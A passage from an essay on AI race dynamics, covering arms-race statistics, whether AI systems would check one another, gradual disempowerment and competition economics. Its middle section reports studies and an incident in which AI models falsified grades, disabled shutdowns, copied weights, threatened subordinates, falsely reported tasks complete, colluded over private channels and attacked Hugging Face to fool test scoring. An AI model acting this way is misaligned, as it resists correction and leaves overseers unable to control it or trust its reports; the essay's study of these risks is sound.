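| Sample | 257 | 14 of 53 (26 percent) | 17 of 204 (8 percent) |
| Miller | 2,324 | 20 of 95 (21 percent) | 180 of 2,229 (8 percent) |

Wallace's figures are almost certainly too high. He never published his measure of arms races, and Diehl couldn't reproduce it. Miller adds that the formula would probably have counted some one-sided build-ups as arms races. Wallace also counted each world war as many separate conflicts between pairs of countries, including one between the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, years after the war began.

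Diehl found no clear link between arms races and war, but a moderate link would have been hard to detect with only 13 arms races. Sample found a significant link with every measure and list, even after removing the disputed pairs from the world wars. Many of the races that Wallace and Diehl had classed as peaceful were between countries that went to war within five years.

All these counts begin with a dispute, when deterrence has already failed, so they would miss any disputes that arms races prevented. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, therefore identified arms races without looking at whether a dispute followed. Their list of 71 races is available in peacesciencer's *Conventional Arms Races During Periods of Rivalry*. They found that arms races between rival states from 1816 to 1993 made both disputes and wars more likely, with no sign of deterrence.

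Hostility might still explain the link between arms races and war, since governments that expect a war buy weapons. An imaginary set of 1,000 disputes, in which arms races have no effect, shows how. In 200 of them, the two states are bitter enemies. Half of these disputes follow an arms race, and 30 percent end in war, with or without a race. The other 800 are milder, so only 5 percent follow a race and 5 percent end in war, again with or without a race. In total, war follows 32 of the 140 disputes with a race, or 23 percent, and 68 of the 860 without one, or 8 percent. The races caused none of these wars, yet the percentages are close to those Sample and Miller found in real disputes.

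Gibler and colleagues tried to allow for this by studying only rivals and modelling the start of a dispute separately from its escalation. That helps, but some rivals hate each other more than others. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, wanted better tests of whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. Sample (2016), in the historical study *Anticipating War?*, agrees that states anticipate wars over territory. But they make their final preparations after years of worsening relations, and she thinks arms build-ups help to make those relations worse.

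Evidence from military budgets weakly suggests the opposite. In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) studied 161 countries over 75 years. They found no short-run rise in conflict after spending increased, and a 12 percent increase was associated with a 2 percent lower likelihood of conflict ten years later. That result comes mostly from civil wars. For pairs of states, they found a reduction only when they also counted indirect conflict, such as support for the other side's enemies. An article in War on the Rocks makes the much stronger claim that every war that followed a build-up happened because the victim was weak. This claim is hard to test because attackers usually choose victims they think they can beat.

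The statistics are a reason to worry about an AI race, but they don't show that it would end in war. Even in Sample's and Miller's counts, about three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars. Nioutsikos and colleagues note that the link Sample found between arms races and war among major powers holds only before 1945. Nuclear weapons may be the reason. If so, the older wars are a poor guide to relations between the United States and China.

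### Where AI parity looks safer

Those nuclear weapons are one advantage the rivals of 1914 lacked. A government can lose an AI race and still have enough missiles to deter an invasion. Today's follower is also closer to the leader. Germany took more than three years to match the Dreadnought and the Soviet Union took four to match the atomic bomb, while China's AI companies trail by months. However, a month matters more when progress is fast.

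AI systems also offset some of their own cost. A battleship or a warhead can serve its purpose without being used in combat, but it produces nothing in the meantime, whereas AI systems write software and do research every day. A government therefore has less reason to go to war just to escape the expense of keeping up with its rivals.

AI's usefulness also makes limits harder to agree on. The superpowers could scrap thousands of warheads without making anyone poorer, but a cap on AI would mean giving up medicines and economic growth. Compliance would also be harder to check. Inspectors could tell a stored missile from a launched one, whereas the same AI model can search for flaws in its owner's software or a rival's, so inspecting the model may not reveal how it is being used.

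Private companies have mixed effects on stability. Private shipyards built many of the dreadnoughts, but governments ordered and owned them. AI companies decide for themselves what to develop and sell it to customers in many countries, which spreads the technology and helps followers keep up. They would also lose business in a war. But Bönker notes that cuts in shipbuilding were politically difficult because they would have hurt the industry and the wider economy. AI companies have at least as much to lose from a limit on AI development, and a treaty between two governments would work only if each could control its own companies.

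### Where it looks more dangerous

Two states are far ahead in AI, as two were in the earlier races, so the number of leaders is no worse for stability than before. But many more others can follow them. After eight decades, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, largely because the materials are hard to make, and the United States and Russia still own 86 percent of the warheads. A trained AI model can be copied in hours, so two governments that restrained each other would still have to worry about everyone with a copy.

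Progress in AI is also harder to see than a naval or nuclear buildup. Battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreign observers could watch, yet in 1909 many in Britain believed that Germany was secretly building faster, while Germans feared a sudden British attack. Governments keep the size of their nuclear arsenals secret, but satellites can photograph missile silos. AI rivals can easily hide their best algorithms, so they have more reason than Britain and Germany did to expect the worst of each other.

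A lead in AI may also compound, because an AI system might help design its successor, which a battleship could not do. And a breakthrough in AI would erase less of the leader's advantage than the Dreadnought did in 1906, when Britain's older battleships lost most of their value. A company can usually run a new training method on the chips it already owns, so the actor with the most computing power would lose little.

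The nuclear and AI races are starting to overlap. *World nuclear forces*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that AI now contributes to many of the systems governments use to command their nuclear forces. AI might catch false alarms sooner, but it could also leave officers less time to question a warning. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had time to doubt his computer when it falsely reported a US missile attack.

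The most important difference is that AI could endanger its own maker without any war. Warheads can explode by accident, but they have no aims, and a government can keep them from destroying its cities by not starting a nuclear war. A misaligned AI system could turn against its developers even while the great powers were at peace, and missiles on submarines would not deter it. Governments that understood this would have a reason to cooperate that Tirpitz never had. The superpowers had a similar reason, the fear of nuclear war, but they still took seven years after the Cuban missile crisis to begin serious talks.

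## Whether AI systems would check one another

Other AI systems might deter a misaligned AI system, which missiles can't do. If several systems had similar strength, each could watch the rest and warn people about dangerous behaviour. Power would then be balanced among the AI systems as well as among the states and companies that own them.

### Rewards for informers

David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, argues for such a balance in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*. Brin thinks the only method that has ever restrained powerful people is making them compete under rules, as in courts, markets, science and elections. A lawyer, for example, has every reason to expose the other side's lies and is usually better than the jury at spotting them. Brin expects AI systems to become too fast for people to supervise, so he would reward them for denouncing one another. A system that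 stopped something harmful might earn more memory, computing power or access to physical resources. People wouldn't have to define every kind of misconduct in advance, and the systems keeping watch would become more capable along with those they watched.

Brin repeated the argument in *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities* (Brin, 2026). He overstates it, since courts and markets also depend on police and on many people who behave honestly when nobody is looking.

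Nobody can reward or punish an AI system without knowing which one it is, and a single model may run as thousands of copies. Brin therefore wants every highly capable system to have a registered name and a "Soul Kernel", a part of itself kept on one particular computer. Others could check the kernel as they would a driving licence. People and AI systems would refuse to do business with any system without a kernel, and he thinks such a boycott could spread faster than a law.

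Rewarding informers with computing power could undermine Brin's plan. He wants the systems to be about equally strong, but the best informer would outgrow the others.

The engineer Eric Drexler makes a related argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which draws on his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He would avoid building AI individuals at all. Instead, some systems would propose plans, others would look for faults in them, people would choose among the plans, and specialised systems would carry out and monitor each step. He argues that even if no single system is trustworthy, the systems will find it hard to collude to deceive people when they are numerous and varied, can't communicate freely, and any one of them could expose the deception.

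Suppose each of 20 AI systems has a 90 percent chance of going along with a deception, and one honest report would expose it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 90 percent, the same as with a single system, so extra systems make exposure more likely only if they sometimes decide differently.

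Brin's plan conflicts with Drexler's because permanent identities would create conditions that make collusion easier. Drexler lists repeated dealings, in which each system can see what the others did, among those conditions. A registered system could build a reputation for honesty with people and also a reputation among other AI systems for keeping their secrets.

In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, an essay from January 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge compares a future in which a single AI controls everything (monotheism) with one in which many AI systems of roughly equal power compete and cooperate (polytheism). Millidge leans towards expecting polytheism. Training a new model takes three to six months, so in a close race the leader would finish few rounds of self-improvement before its rivals caught up. AI research also seems to bring diminishing returns, and weaker systems could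 join forces against a leader.

Millidge sees two advantages for people in a world of many AI systems. They would get more than one attempt at alignment, because later systems could correct the faults of earlier ones. And a few misaligned systems need not be fatal if aligned ones can contain them, as societies contain criminals. This fails if attack is far easier than defence. Millidge also worries that competition would favour systems that devote no resources to helping people, and that the values of aligned systems might drift as they learned from one another.

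Mutual checking protects people only if the AI systems have different aims, can detect one another's misconduct, and gain by reporting it, and if people can act on the reports.

### Shared flaws and merged aims

Different models seem to share flaws, perhaps because companies train them on much the same text. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduced a measure of how often two models make the same mistakes, after allowing for chance. More capable models had more mistakes in common. Models that graded other models' answers also gave higher marks to the models most like themselves, so an AI monitor might be lenient even without collusion.

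A shared weakness can cancel most of the benefit of having several AI systems check for deception. Suppose five systems each miss 20 percent of deceptions. If their failures are independent, only 0.03 percent of deceptions get past all five (0.2⁵). But if half of each system's misses come from a weakness that all five share, about 10 percent get past all five, roughly 300 times as many.

AI systems with different aims might also make a bargain that leaves people out. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggests that several AI systems could build a joint successor that pursued all their goals, or fuse their minds to avoid wasteful competition. For example, two equally strong systems might dispute resources worth 100, and a fight would destroy 20. Each can expect 40 from fighting but 50 from a successor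 that serves both aims equally, so both have reason to prefer the successor even if they don't like each other or want the same things.

A merger between AI systems would solve the commitment problem that leads states to attack early, because neither partner could break its promise afterward. It would make peace among the AI systems more secure but also end the rivalry that was supposed to protect people.

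Merging may be hard, though. Each partner would have to verify that the successor had the agreed aims, and nobody can yet do that for a large neural network. If AI systems learned how, people might be able to use the same methods to check the AI systems. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) predicts that systems will take an unpredictable amount of time to adopt roughly the same aims. Its author thinks people may have enough bargaining power to get some of their own values included, but is uneasy about relying on that. Two AI systems with unrelated aims have no special reason to side with each other against people if people have something to offer and can make promises the systems believe.

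### What models did when they could report

In several recent experiments, AI models protected one another instead of reporting honestly. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave eight models routine work at a fictional company, such as grading another model's answers or managing files. Doing the work properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody told the models to prevent this, but all eight sometimes tried to, for instance by falsifying grades, disabling the shutdown or copying the other model's parameters to another computer.

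*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports some of the rates from a first version with seven models. Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7 percent of trials when it had previously cooperated well with the other model. All seven gave some protection even to models that had been uncooperative. Unusually, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 objected openly and refused to do the work.

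Most of the models also acted to protect themselves more often when another model was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31 percent of trials when it had information about a peer and in 1 percent when it didn't. If this carries over to real use, each AI system would be harder to control in a world with many of them.

Google DeepMind had found that models in earlier tests resisted their own shutdown largely because the instructions stressed the importance of reaching a goal. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley research, told Kahn that her team's instructions contained no such emphasis. She doesn't know what causes the behaviour. The models may be playing a role, imitating stories in their training data, or overapplying a rule against causing harm.

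*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, found the same general pattern, although some of Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the originals by more than 20 percentage points. It also tested four models with a human employee in place of the AI peer, where a bad review would cost the employee their job. The models protected the human about as much as the AI peer, so they seem reluctant to harm any colleague rather than loyal to other machines.

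That is still a problem for Brin, because an AI system that protects its peers won't report on them reliably. Models also protected each other more after cooperating well, so systems that had worked together for months might be especially unreliable judges of one another. Incentives do seem to matter, however, since some models graded accurately when they believed people were monitoring them and cheated when they believed nobody was. Rewards might therefore produce honest reports where people can check them, but Brin needs AI systems to report honestly even in cases people can't check.

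*Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (2026) tested how models manage another model that refuses to do a task. Anthropic's models neither threatened the subordinate nor lied about the result, but models from every other developer in the test made threats. Grok and Gemini also falsely reported that the task was complete. Google's models protected a peer in one experiment and threatened a subordinate in this one, which suggests that a model's role matters more than any general loyalty to AI. A manager willing to threaten a subordinate might also stop another model from reporting misconduct.

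### Secret cooperation

In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would favour each other at their team's expense. They built simulated workplaces in which AI agents shared a goal, such as arranging meetings or moving hospital patients, then gave two of the agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude. In 11 of 19 models, the pair did better relative to their teammates with the channel than without it.

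This is weak evidence of spontaneous collusion, because 11 or more of the 19 models would move in the pair's favour about a third of the time if the channel had no effect and each model's result was equally likely to move either way. Models can evidently collude when asked to, since 15 of the 19 did better when the pair was instructed to pursue its joint interest. Luck alone would produce 15 or more only about 1 percent of the time.

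When nobody had asked the models to collude, an AI judge that read their messages found a marked increase in signs of collusion in only two of the 19. There may have been little collusion, or the judge may have missed some. Monitoring the private channel and checking agents' claims against the facts both reduced collusion. Most teams consisted of copies of one model, which makes collusion easiest, so models from rival companies might collude less.

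The largest case outside the laboratory was in July 2026. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks, many of which were impossible, and meant to keep the agents isolated. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how to fool their test's automated scoring.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. Three to six considered alerting people, but none did. Many agents took risks with their own tasks to help the group, even when they had nothing to gain.

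The agents did sometimes restrain one another. When one asked the group for permission to email a stranger for access to data, another objected that this would be manipulative, and the first dropped the idea. So they could recognise misconduct and stop it, but they raised the matter with the group rather than with humans.

This is strong evidence against relying on copies of the same model to report one another. It is much weaker evidence about independent rivals, because about 95 percent of the agents ran on a single research model and the rest on another OpenAI model. An OpenAI researcher also said that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. A few of the agents that thought of reporting saw no way to reach a person, so giving every agent a simple way to do so would be an easy first step.

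### Who judges the accusations

Wijk and colleagues had far more material than three people could read in six days. They used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis, mostly from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. The model made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was examining. They found no sign that it had deliberately misled them, but they couldn't rule it out.

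Rewarding AI systems for reporting one another would add to people's work by encouraging false accusations. Suppose AI systems take 100,000 important actions, of which 100 are harmful. If a watcher reports 95 percent of the harmful actions and wrongly reports 1 percent of the others, people receive 95 true accusations and 999 false ones. Penalties for false accusations would help, but someone would first have to find out which were false.

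Brin's comparison with lawyers and companies also leaves out the stronger authority that keeps them in check. A court can restrain both sides of a case because the judge can follow the arguments and the state can enforce the verdict. A balance among AI systems would need a stronger authority too. Brin declines to say how courts for AI systems would work, and his boycott works only while the systems need customers. If people could no longer shut down a dangerous system, they could only hope that other AI systems would do it for them.

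### Losing control without a takeover

Even if AI systems exposed every lie and theft, people could still lose control of the future through ordinary competition. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described how in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his main story, companies begin to use AI for management because it is faster and cheaper, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until together they can supply everything they need without human workers or customers. Their activity eventually uses up things people need to live, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, but by then people depend on the companies too much to stop them.

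No AI system in the story has to plan a takeover. Critch calls the cause a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that leads to much the same result whichever actors take part. If one company's managers became more considerate, a less considerate company would take its place. For example, a company that spends some of its profits on people's welfare might grow by 25 percent a year while a rival grows by 30 percent. If they start at the same size, the considerate company's share of their combined output falls to 31 percent after 20 years and 12 percent after 50. AI systems checking one another would not prevent this, because the rival has done nothing that an informer could report.

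*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends the argument to governments and culture. Governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Companies need customers and staff, and cultures have always needed people to pass them on. If AI takes over these roles, institutions lose much of their practical reason to act on what people want, even if the formal rules stay the same. When people lose influence in one area, they can lose it in others too. For example, a state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has a reason to write laws that suit them.

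Both accounts are forecasts, and both seem to underrate how much people could do while the change was under way. Voters and shareholders would see jobs and influence disappearing years before the change was complete, and aligned AI systems would presumably warn them. Even so, every government could understand the danger and still wait for the others to act first, because a country that restricts its automated companies may fall behind one that doesn't.

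### Property, law and representatives

Property might protect people whose skills are no longer valuable. Someone who owns a fixed share of a fast-growing AI economy becomes richer without working. But people who own nothing would depend on the owners or the government, and all property rights depend on someone being willing to enforce them.

The legal scholar Peter Salib thinks AI systems could come to have their own interest in the law. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), an interview about his work with Simon Goldstein, he says that under present law, people and misaligned AI systems could at best ignore each other, and each side might still fear an attack by the other. Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue. Both sides could then gain from trade year after year, and would lose those gains if they fought.

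*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal form called an "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, including computing power, and appear in court under its own name. Courts could hold its human owners responsible. The AI systems in charge would have good reason to share control only with systems with the same goals, so they would sort themselves into lasting groups. This would provide some of the stable identity that Brin wants without tying each system to a particular computer.

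The strongest objection is that AI systems could enforce rules among themselves that don't protect people. European colonial powers often respected one another's property while taking land from the people who lived on it. If human owners contributed nothing that AI systems needed, the systems might take their property without damaging trust in contracts between AI systems. Giving AI systems rights would also let misaligned ones accumulate wealth legally, which would make their promises more valuable but a later betrayal more dangerous.

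Aligned AI representatives could help people keep up. A person who can't follow a negotiation among thousands of fast AI systems could have an aligned one bargain for them. But this requires alignment to succeed, and mutual checking was appealing largely because it might work even if alignment failed. Representatives that spend part of their income on people would also grow more slowly than rivals that support nobody.

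To protect people for long, the representatives would therefore need enough power to tax or restrain those rivals, or at least enough that other AI systems needed them as allies. Otherwise nobody would have a reason to defend them, as with the smallest of the four states in the earlier coalition example.

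## Whether rivalry speeds up invention

Competition might leave people behind, but it might also make a world with several powers more inventive. Historians have asked whether Europe overtook China because it was divided into rival states, and economists have asked whether companies invent more when they have strong competitors.

### Why a divided Europe might have invented more

For much of history, China was the most economically developed part of the world, and a single empire usually ruled it. By the nineteenth century, western Europe was far ahead, although no empire since Rome had ruled most of it for long. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) notes that scholars since Montesquieu have attributed Europe's success to its political division.

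One reason is that dissenters could leave. Mokyr's *Creativity, Diversity, and Technological Development* argues that rulers and churches found it almost impossible to suppress unorthodox ideas, because original thinkers could move to another state. Their books could also be published abroad. After the Inquisition condemned Galileo in 1633, a Dutch printer published his next major work in Leiden. According to Mokyr's *How Europe became so rich* (2017), rulers also competed for talented people, and someone turned away by one court could try another. Columbus, for example, got his ships from Spain after Portugal refused him.

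Europe's political division could have left each country's thinkers with a tiny audience. In a column for VoxEU, Mokyr explains that Europe avoided this because educated people shared Latin, a classical heritage and a Church that crossed borders. Writers had many possible protectors and could find readers across the continent.

The historian Walter Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019) attributes Europe's later success to the fact that nobody rebuilt the Roman Empire, which left room for competing states. The Engelsberg Ideas essay *Joel Mokyr's economy of ideas* objects that Scheidel concentrates on the failure to restore the empire in the sixth century, although would-be conquerors as late as Napoleon also failed, in very different conditions. The essay adds that the claim that division sustained itself is nearly circular.

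Another argument is that military rivalry speeds up invention. *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence* (Hoffman, 2011) compares the surviving prices of cannons, handguns and gunpowder in England, France and Germany with the cost of labour and materials. If muskets get cheaper while wages and iron don't, gunmakers have probably learned to make them more efficiently. Hoffman found that productivity in the arms industry grew quickly for centuries, which was almost unknown in other pre-industrial economies. His figures probably understate the progress, since they leave out better tactics, training and ships.

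Hoffman describes these wars as a tournament, a contest in which rivals spend heavily on a prize that only the winner gets. His 2015 book, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, sets out the conditions under which a tournament improves weapons. Rulers must fight often and spend huge sums on war. They must rely more on the new technology, in this case gunpowder, than on older weapons, and be free to copy one another's improvements. They must also be fairly evenly matched, because a ruler who is sure to win or lose has little reason to spend.

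Japan provides a rough test. During the civil wars of the sixteenth century, Japanese armies discovered volley fire, in which rows of musketeers take turns shooting and reloading, about 20 years before western Europeans did. The wars stopped after one family unified the country around 1600, and by the late seventeenth century Japan's military technology had fallen behind. Similarly, Ko and colleagues report that China's real military spending shrank steadily from 1755, when the Qing dynasty conquered its last major nomadic rival, until the 1850s.

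Some of this military progress helped civilians. John Wilkinson's machine for boring cannons, patented in 1774, also made cylinders accurate enough for James Watt's steam engine. But guns are a small part of technology, and a state can stop improving them while still inventing other things.

### What models of division explain

Ko and colleagues wanted to know why China was usually united and Europe wasn't. In their model, a continent is a line that holds either one state or two. Invaders may come from one end or both, and armies get weaker with distance from their capital. A severe threat from one end favours a single empire, because a small state next to the invaders lacks the resources to hold them off while competing with the state behind it. Threats from both ends favour two states, each with an army near its own frontier. China's main danger was nomads from the northern steppe, while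 Europe faced Vikings, Arabs, Magyars and others from several directions.

The historical record fits the model reasonably well. Each additional nomadic attack per decade is associated with a 6.3 to 8.3 percentage point higher chance, in the long run, that China was united. At the average of 2.5 attacks per decade, that comes to 16 to 21 points.

In this model, an empire without outside enemies needs no army, but two rival states will arm against each other even when nobody else threatens them. The empire can therefore tax its people less, and its population grows faster in peacetime. But when invaders come, the rivals' armies protect more of the continent than an empire's would. Ko and colleagues count five wars in China before 1750 that killed more than five million people each, compared with two in Europe, though such old figures are speculative. They think these population collapses were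 a major barrier to sustained growth in China.

The model does not include invention. Growth in it means population growth, and Europe does better in bad times because its disasters stay local. The model therefore supports the idea that several powers are more resilient than one, but it does not show whether rivalry made anyone more creative.

*The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) simulates the growth of states across Eurasia using detailed data on terrain and farmland. Terrain alone was enough to produce a divided Europe and a united China, but it wasn't necessary, because the large core of productive land in northern China led to the same result. In both versions, geography keeps Europe divided whether or not its states deliberately balance against a leader. Geography doesn't separate AI companies in this way, so parity among them would need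 some other support, and Europe's long division is a poor reason to expect that parity to last.

### Song China, divided India and the cost of war

Division alone does not seem to be enough to produce rapid invention, since Europe was divided for centuries before it pulled ahead. It had 37 states in the year 600 and 114 in 1300, by the count that Ko and colleagues use, and China was more advanced for most of that time.

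Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), people in China invented movable type, developed gunpowder weapons and began to navigate by compass, and the government issued paper money. The Song ruled most of China, so a large, mostly unified state can be very inventive. But the Song also had powerful enemies to the north, and both sides improved gunpowder weapons while they fought. Song China is therefore weak evidence against the value of outside rivals, although movable type has no obvious connection with rivalry between states.

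India is a harder case for those who credit political division with speeding up invention. As the Mughal Empire broke up in the eighteenth century, Mysore, Hyderabad, the Marathas and other powers fought one another and the British East India Company. Their rivalry improved weapons, and the British copied Mysore's iron-cased rockets, but India had no industrial revolution. A defender of Mokyr's account can answer that India lacked Europe's shared market for ideas. That may be right, although Sanskrit and Persian connected educated people across much of India, much as Latin did in Europe. British conquest also left little time to see what rivalry among the Indian states might have produced.

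*How Europe became so rich* lists almost incessant war and protectionism among the costs of Europe's division, but says many scholars now think the benefits were larger in the long run. The Thirty Years War of 1618 to 1648 was as deadly as the worst wars in Chinese history. Europe recovered from it, but states that fought as often with nuclear weapons, or with weapons that advanced AI might invent, could not count on surviving long enough for the benefits to outweigh the costs.

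The historical evidence best supports the narrow claim that evenly matched states that keep fighting get better at making weapons. The evidence that rivalry also speeds up science and industry comes mostly from one continent, Europe, which differed from China in many other ways.

### Why a monopolist might invent more, or less

Economists can compare many industries instead of two ends of Eurasia. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) surveys their work, which begins with a disagreement about incentives.

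The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1943 that competition can discourage invention. Research costs money, and a company gets that money back only if it can charge more than its production costs for a while. If rivals copy every invention immediately and drive the price down, nobody has a reason to pay for the research. Governments grant patents to deal with this problem.

In 1962 Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a monopolist has a weaker incentive to invent than Schumpeter's argument suggests. If an invention would bring its owner a profit of 10 a year, a company in a crowded market that earns nothing today would gain the full 10. A monopolist that already earns 6 would gain only 4, because the new profit replaces the old one.

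The monopolist has a stronger incentive to invent if someone else will otherwise do it first. If a newcomer would then share the market, with each company earning 3, the newcomer gains 3 by inventing first, but the monopolist loses 7 by letting that happen. A monopolist may therefore invent little when it feels safe but outspend a challenger it sees coming. Each of these arguments is correct on its own assumptions, so determining the net effect of competition requires evidence.

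### Close rivals and laggards

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) combined these incentives in one model and tested it. Philippe Aghion and his coauthor Peter Howitt shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics with Mokyr.

Each industry in the model has two companies, which are either level or one step apart. For example, level companies might each earn 4, while a company one step ahead earns 10 and its rival earns nothing. Getting ahead is then worth 6. If fiercer price competition cuts the profits of level companies from 4 to 1, getting ahead is worth 9, so level companies do more research to escape the competition. But a company that is behind now earns 1 instead of 4 if it catches up. It may still hope to take the lead later, but it does less research because the immediate reward is smaller.

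As competition increases, the rate of invention first rises and then falls, forming an upside-down U on a graph. When competition is weak, laggards catch up quickly and evenly matched companies are in no hurry to pull ahead. Most industries therefore consist of evenly matched companies, and more competition speeds up invention. When competition is fierce, evenly matched companies soon separate and laggards are slow to catch up. Most industries then consist of a leader and a discouraged follower, and more competition slows invention down.

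The result depends on how quickly laggards can copy the leader without doing research. In the model, more competition always reduces invention if copying is slow enough and always increases it if copying is fast enough. The upside-down U appears at speeds in between. Copying is fast in AI, so competition should be more useful for invention there.

To test the model, Aghion and colleagues used data on 311 British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured invention by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin profit margins were. On their curve, invention peaks where margins are about 5 percent. Their estimates imply that an industry with margins of 10 percent produces about 36 percent fewer weighted patents than one at the peak, and one with margins of 1 percent produces about 31 percent fewer.

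Invention also affects competition, since a company with a better product can raise its margins. Aghion and colleagues therefore looked separately at changes in competition that came from government decisions, such as privatisations and the European single market, and found nearly the same curve.

They also found that more competitive industries had wider productivity gaps between the best company and the rest. When margins fell by five percentage points, the average company's gap with the leader grew by almost five percentage points. Companies' efforts to escape their rivals outweighed any narrowing of the gaps from competition driving the weakest out of business. If AI companies behave the same way, rivalry speeds up their inventions but also widens the gaps between them.

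### How well the curve has held up

The curve's falling side is the most doubtful part. Gelman points out in *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners* (2025) that the raw data seem to level off at high competition, without an obvious decline. The original study fitted a quadratic curve, which made a plateau hard to detect because such a curve has to turn down eventually. In *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025), Gelman then fitted a more flexible curve and still found a rise followed by a fall, with a probability above 99 percent. But that probability depends on the assumption that the curve has the same shape in every industry, from furniture to telecommunications. He also doubts that patents measure invention well, or that margins affect patents within the same year.

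The evidence from other countries is mixed. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, found a mildly negative link between competition and innovation among American manufacturers. He suggests this is because American companies were less evenly matched than British ones, so more of them had fallen behind and were discouraged from innovating. Correa, however, found faster technological progress in more competitive American industries. A study of Spanish companies, cited by Griffith and Van Reenen, also found a positive link, perhaps because weak companies invent to avoid bankruptcy.

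Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the upside-down U has held up reasonably well, and that the link between competition and innovation is on average more positive than negative. Griffith co-wrote the 2005 study, so she isn't a neutral judge, but the conclusion about the average link doesn't depend on the disputed part of the curve, where innovation falls as competition increases.

Two American examples from their survey support opposite conclusions. Innovation increased substantially after the government broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T. But companies in illegal cartels innovated more while the cartels operated than after prosecutors stopped them, apparently because the extra profits paid for research. This second effect matters for AI because research is extremely expensive. Investors have covered much of the cost so far, but if they stopped, fierce price competition could leave companies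 unable to pay for the next model.

### Races for a single prize

Sometimes rivals compete to make the same invention. *Market structure and innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race in which each company pays for a project whose completion date is uncertain, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. A single lab with a steady 10 percent chance of success per year needs ten years on average. Three such labs working independently have a combined rate of 30 percent a year, so the first success comes after about 3.3 years on average (1/0.3).

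More rivals can still enter than is useful to society. Suppose an invention is worth 1 a year to society, each lab's project costs 2, and a patent is worth 9 to the winner. A second lab cuts the wait for the invention from ten years to five, which is worth 5, well above its cost of 2. A third cuts the wait by another 1.7 years, which is worth only 1.7. But the third lab enters anyway, because a one-in-three chance of winning 9 is worth 3 to it. Much of that 3 would otherwise have gone to the other two labs.

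But research also helps companies that didn't pay for it. Griffith and Van Reenen report that most studies find this benefit larger than the waste, so competitive markets usually do too little research. Those studies cover ordinary industries, however, and in an AI race some of what rivals learn from one another may also be dangerous.

Three labs are faster than one in this example because each brings its own resources. If they must share a fixed stock of computing power, whether they are still faster depends on how much they repeat one another's work. Suppose a lab's output grows with the square root of its computing power. A lab with a third of the stock then produces √(1/3), or about 0.58, times as much as a single lab with all of it. Together, the three labs advance at 3 × √(1/3), or about 1.73, times the single lab's speed if their work never overlaps, but at about 0.58 times its speed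 if they all do the same work.

The three labs together produce more than the single lab if more than about 37 percent of each additional lab's work is new. The square-root assumption favours small labs, however. If output rose in direct proportion to computing power, three labs could at best equal the single lab, and only if they never repeated each other's work. Some AI experiments also need one very large training run, which three companies that don't share results can't divide among themselves.

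Rivalry may also increase total computing power. If it triples the total, each of the three labs has as much as the single lab would have had. Then even if all three do exactly the same work, progress is no slower than with one lab, though they waste two-thirds of the money.

### Rivalry among AI companies

AI companies largely meet Hoffman's conditions for a productive tournament. They compete constantly for an enormous prize, spend heavily on much the same technology, and copy one another quickly. The leaders are also closely matched, which is when competition increases innovation most in Aghion's model.

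Google's history illustrates Arrow's point about monopolists. Its researchers invented the transformer in 2017, when the company had little to fear from competitors. In 2021 it demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA but did not offer it to the general public. Google earned most of its money from search advertising, which a good chatbot might have damaged, and it also worried about false or offensive answers. It released a public chatbot in 2023, a few months after its rival OpenAI had a huge success with ChatGPT, which was built on the transformer.

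Rivals' releases still affect one another. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later. At the start of December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. It had been working on that model for months, so the code red can't have led to its development, but it may have affected the release date. Pressure from rivals also led OpenAI to shift effort to ChatGPT from other work, including AI agents for health, which it postponed.

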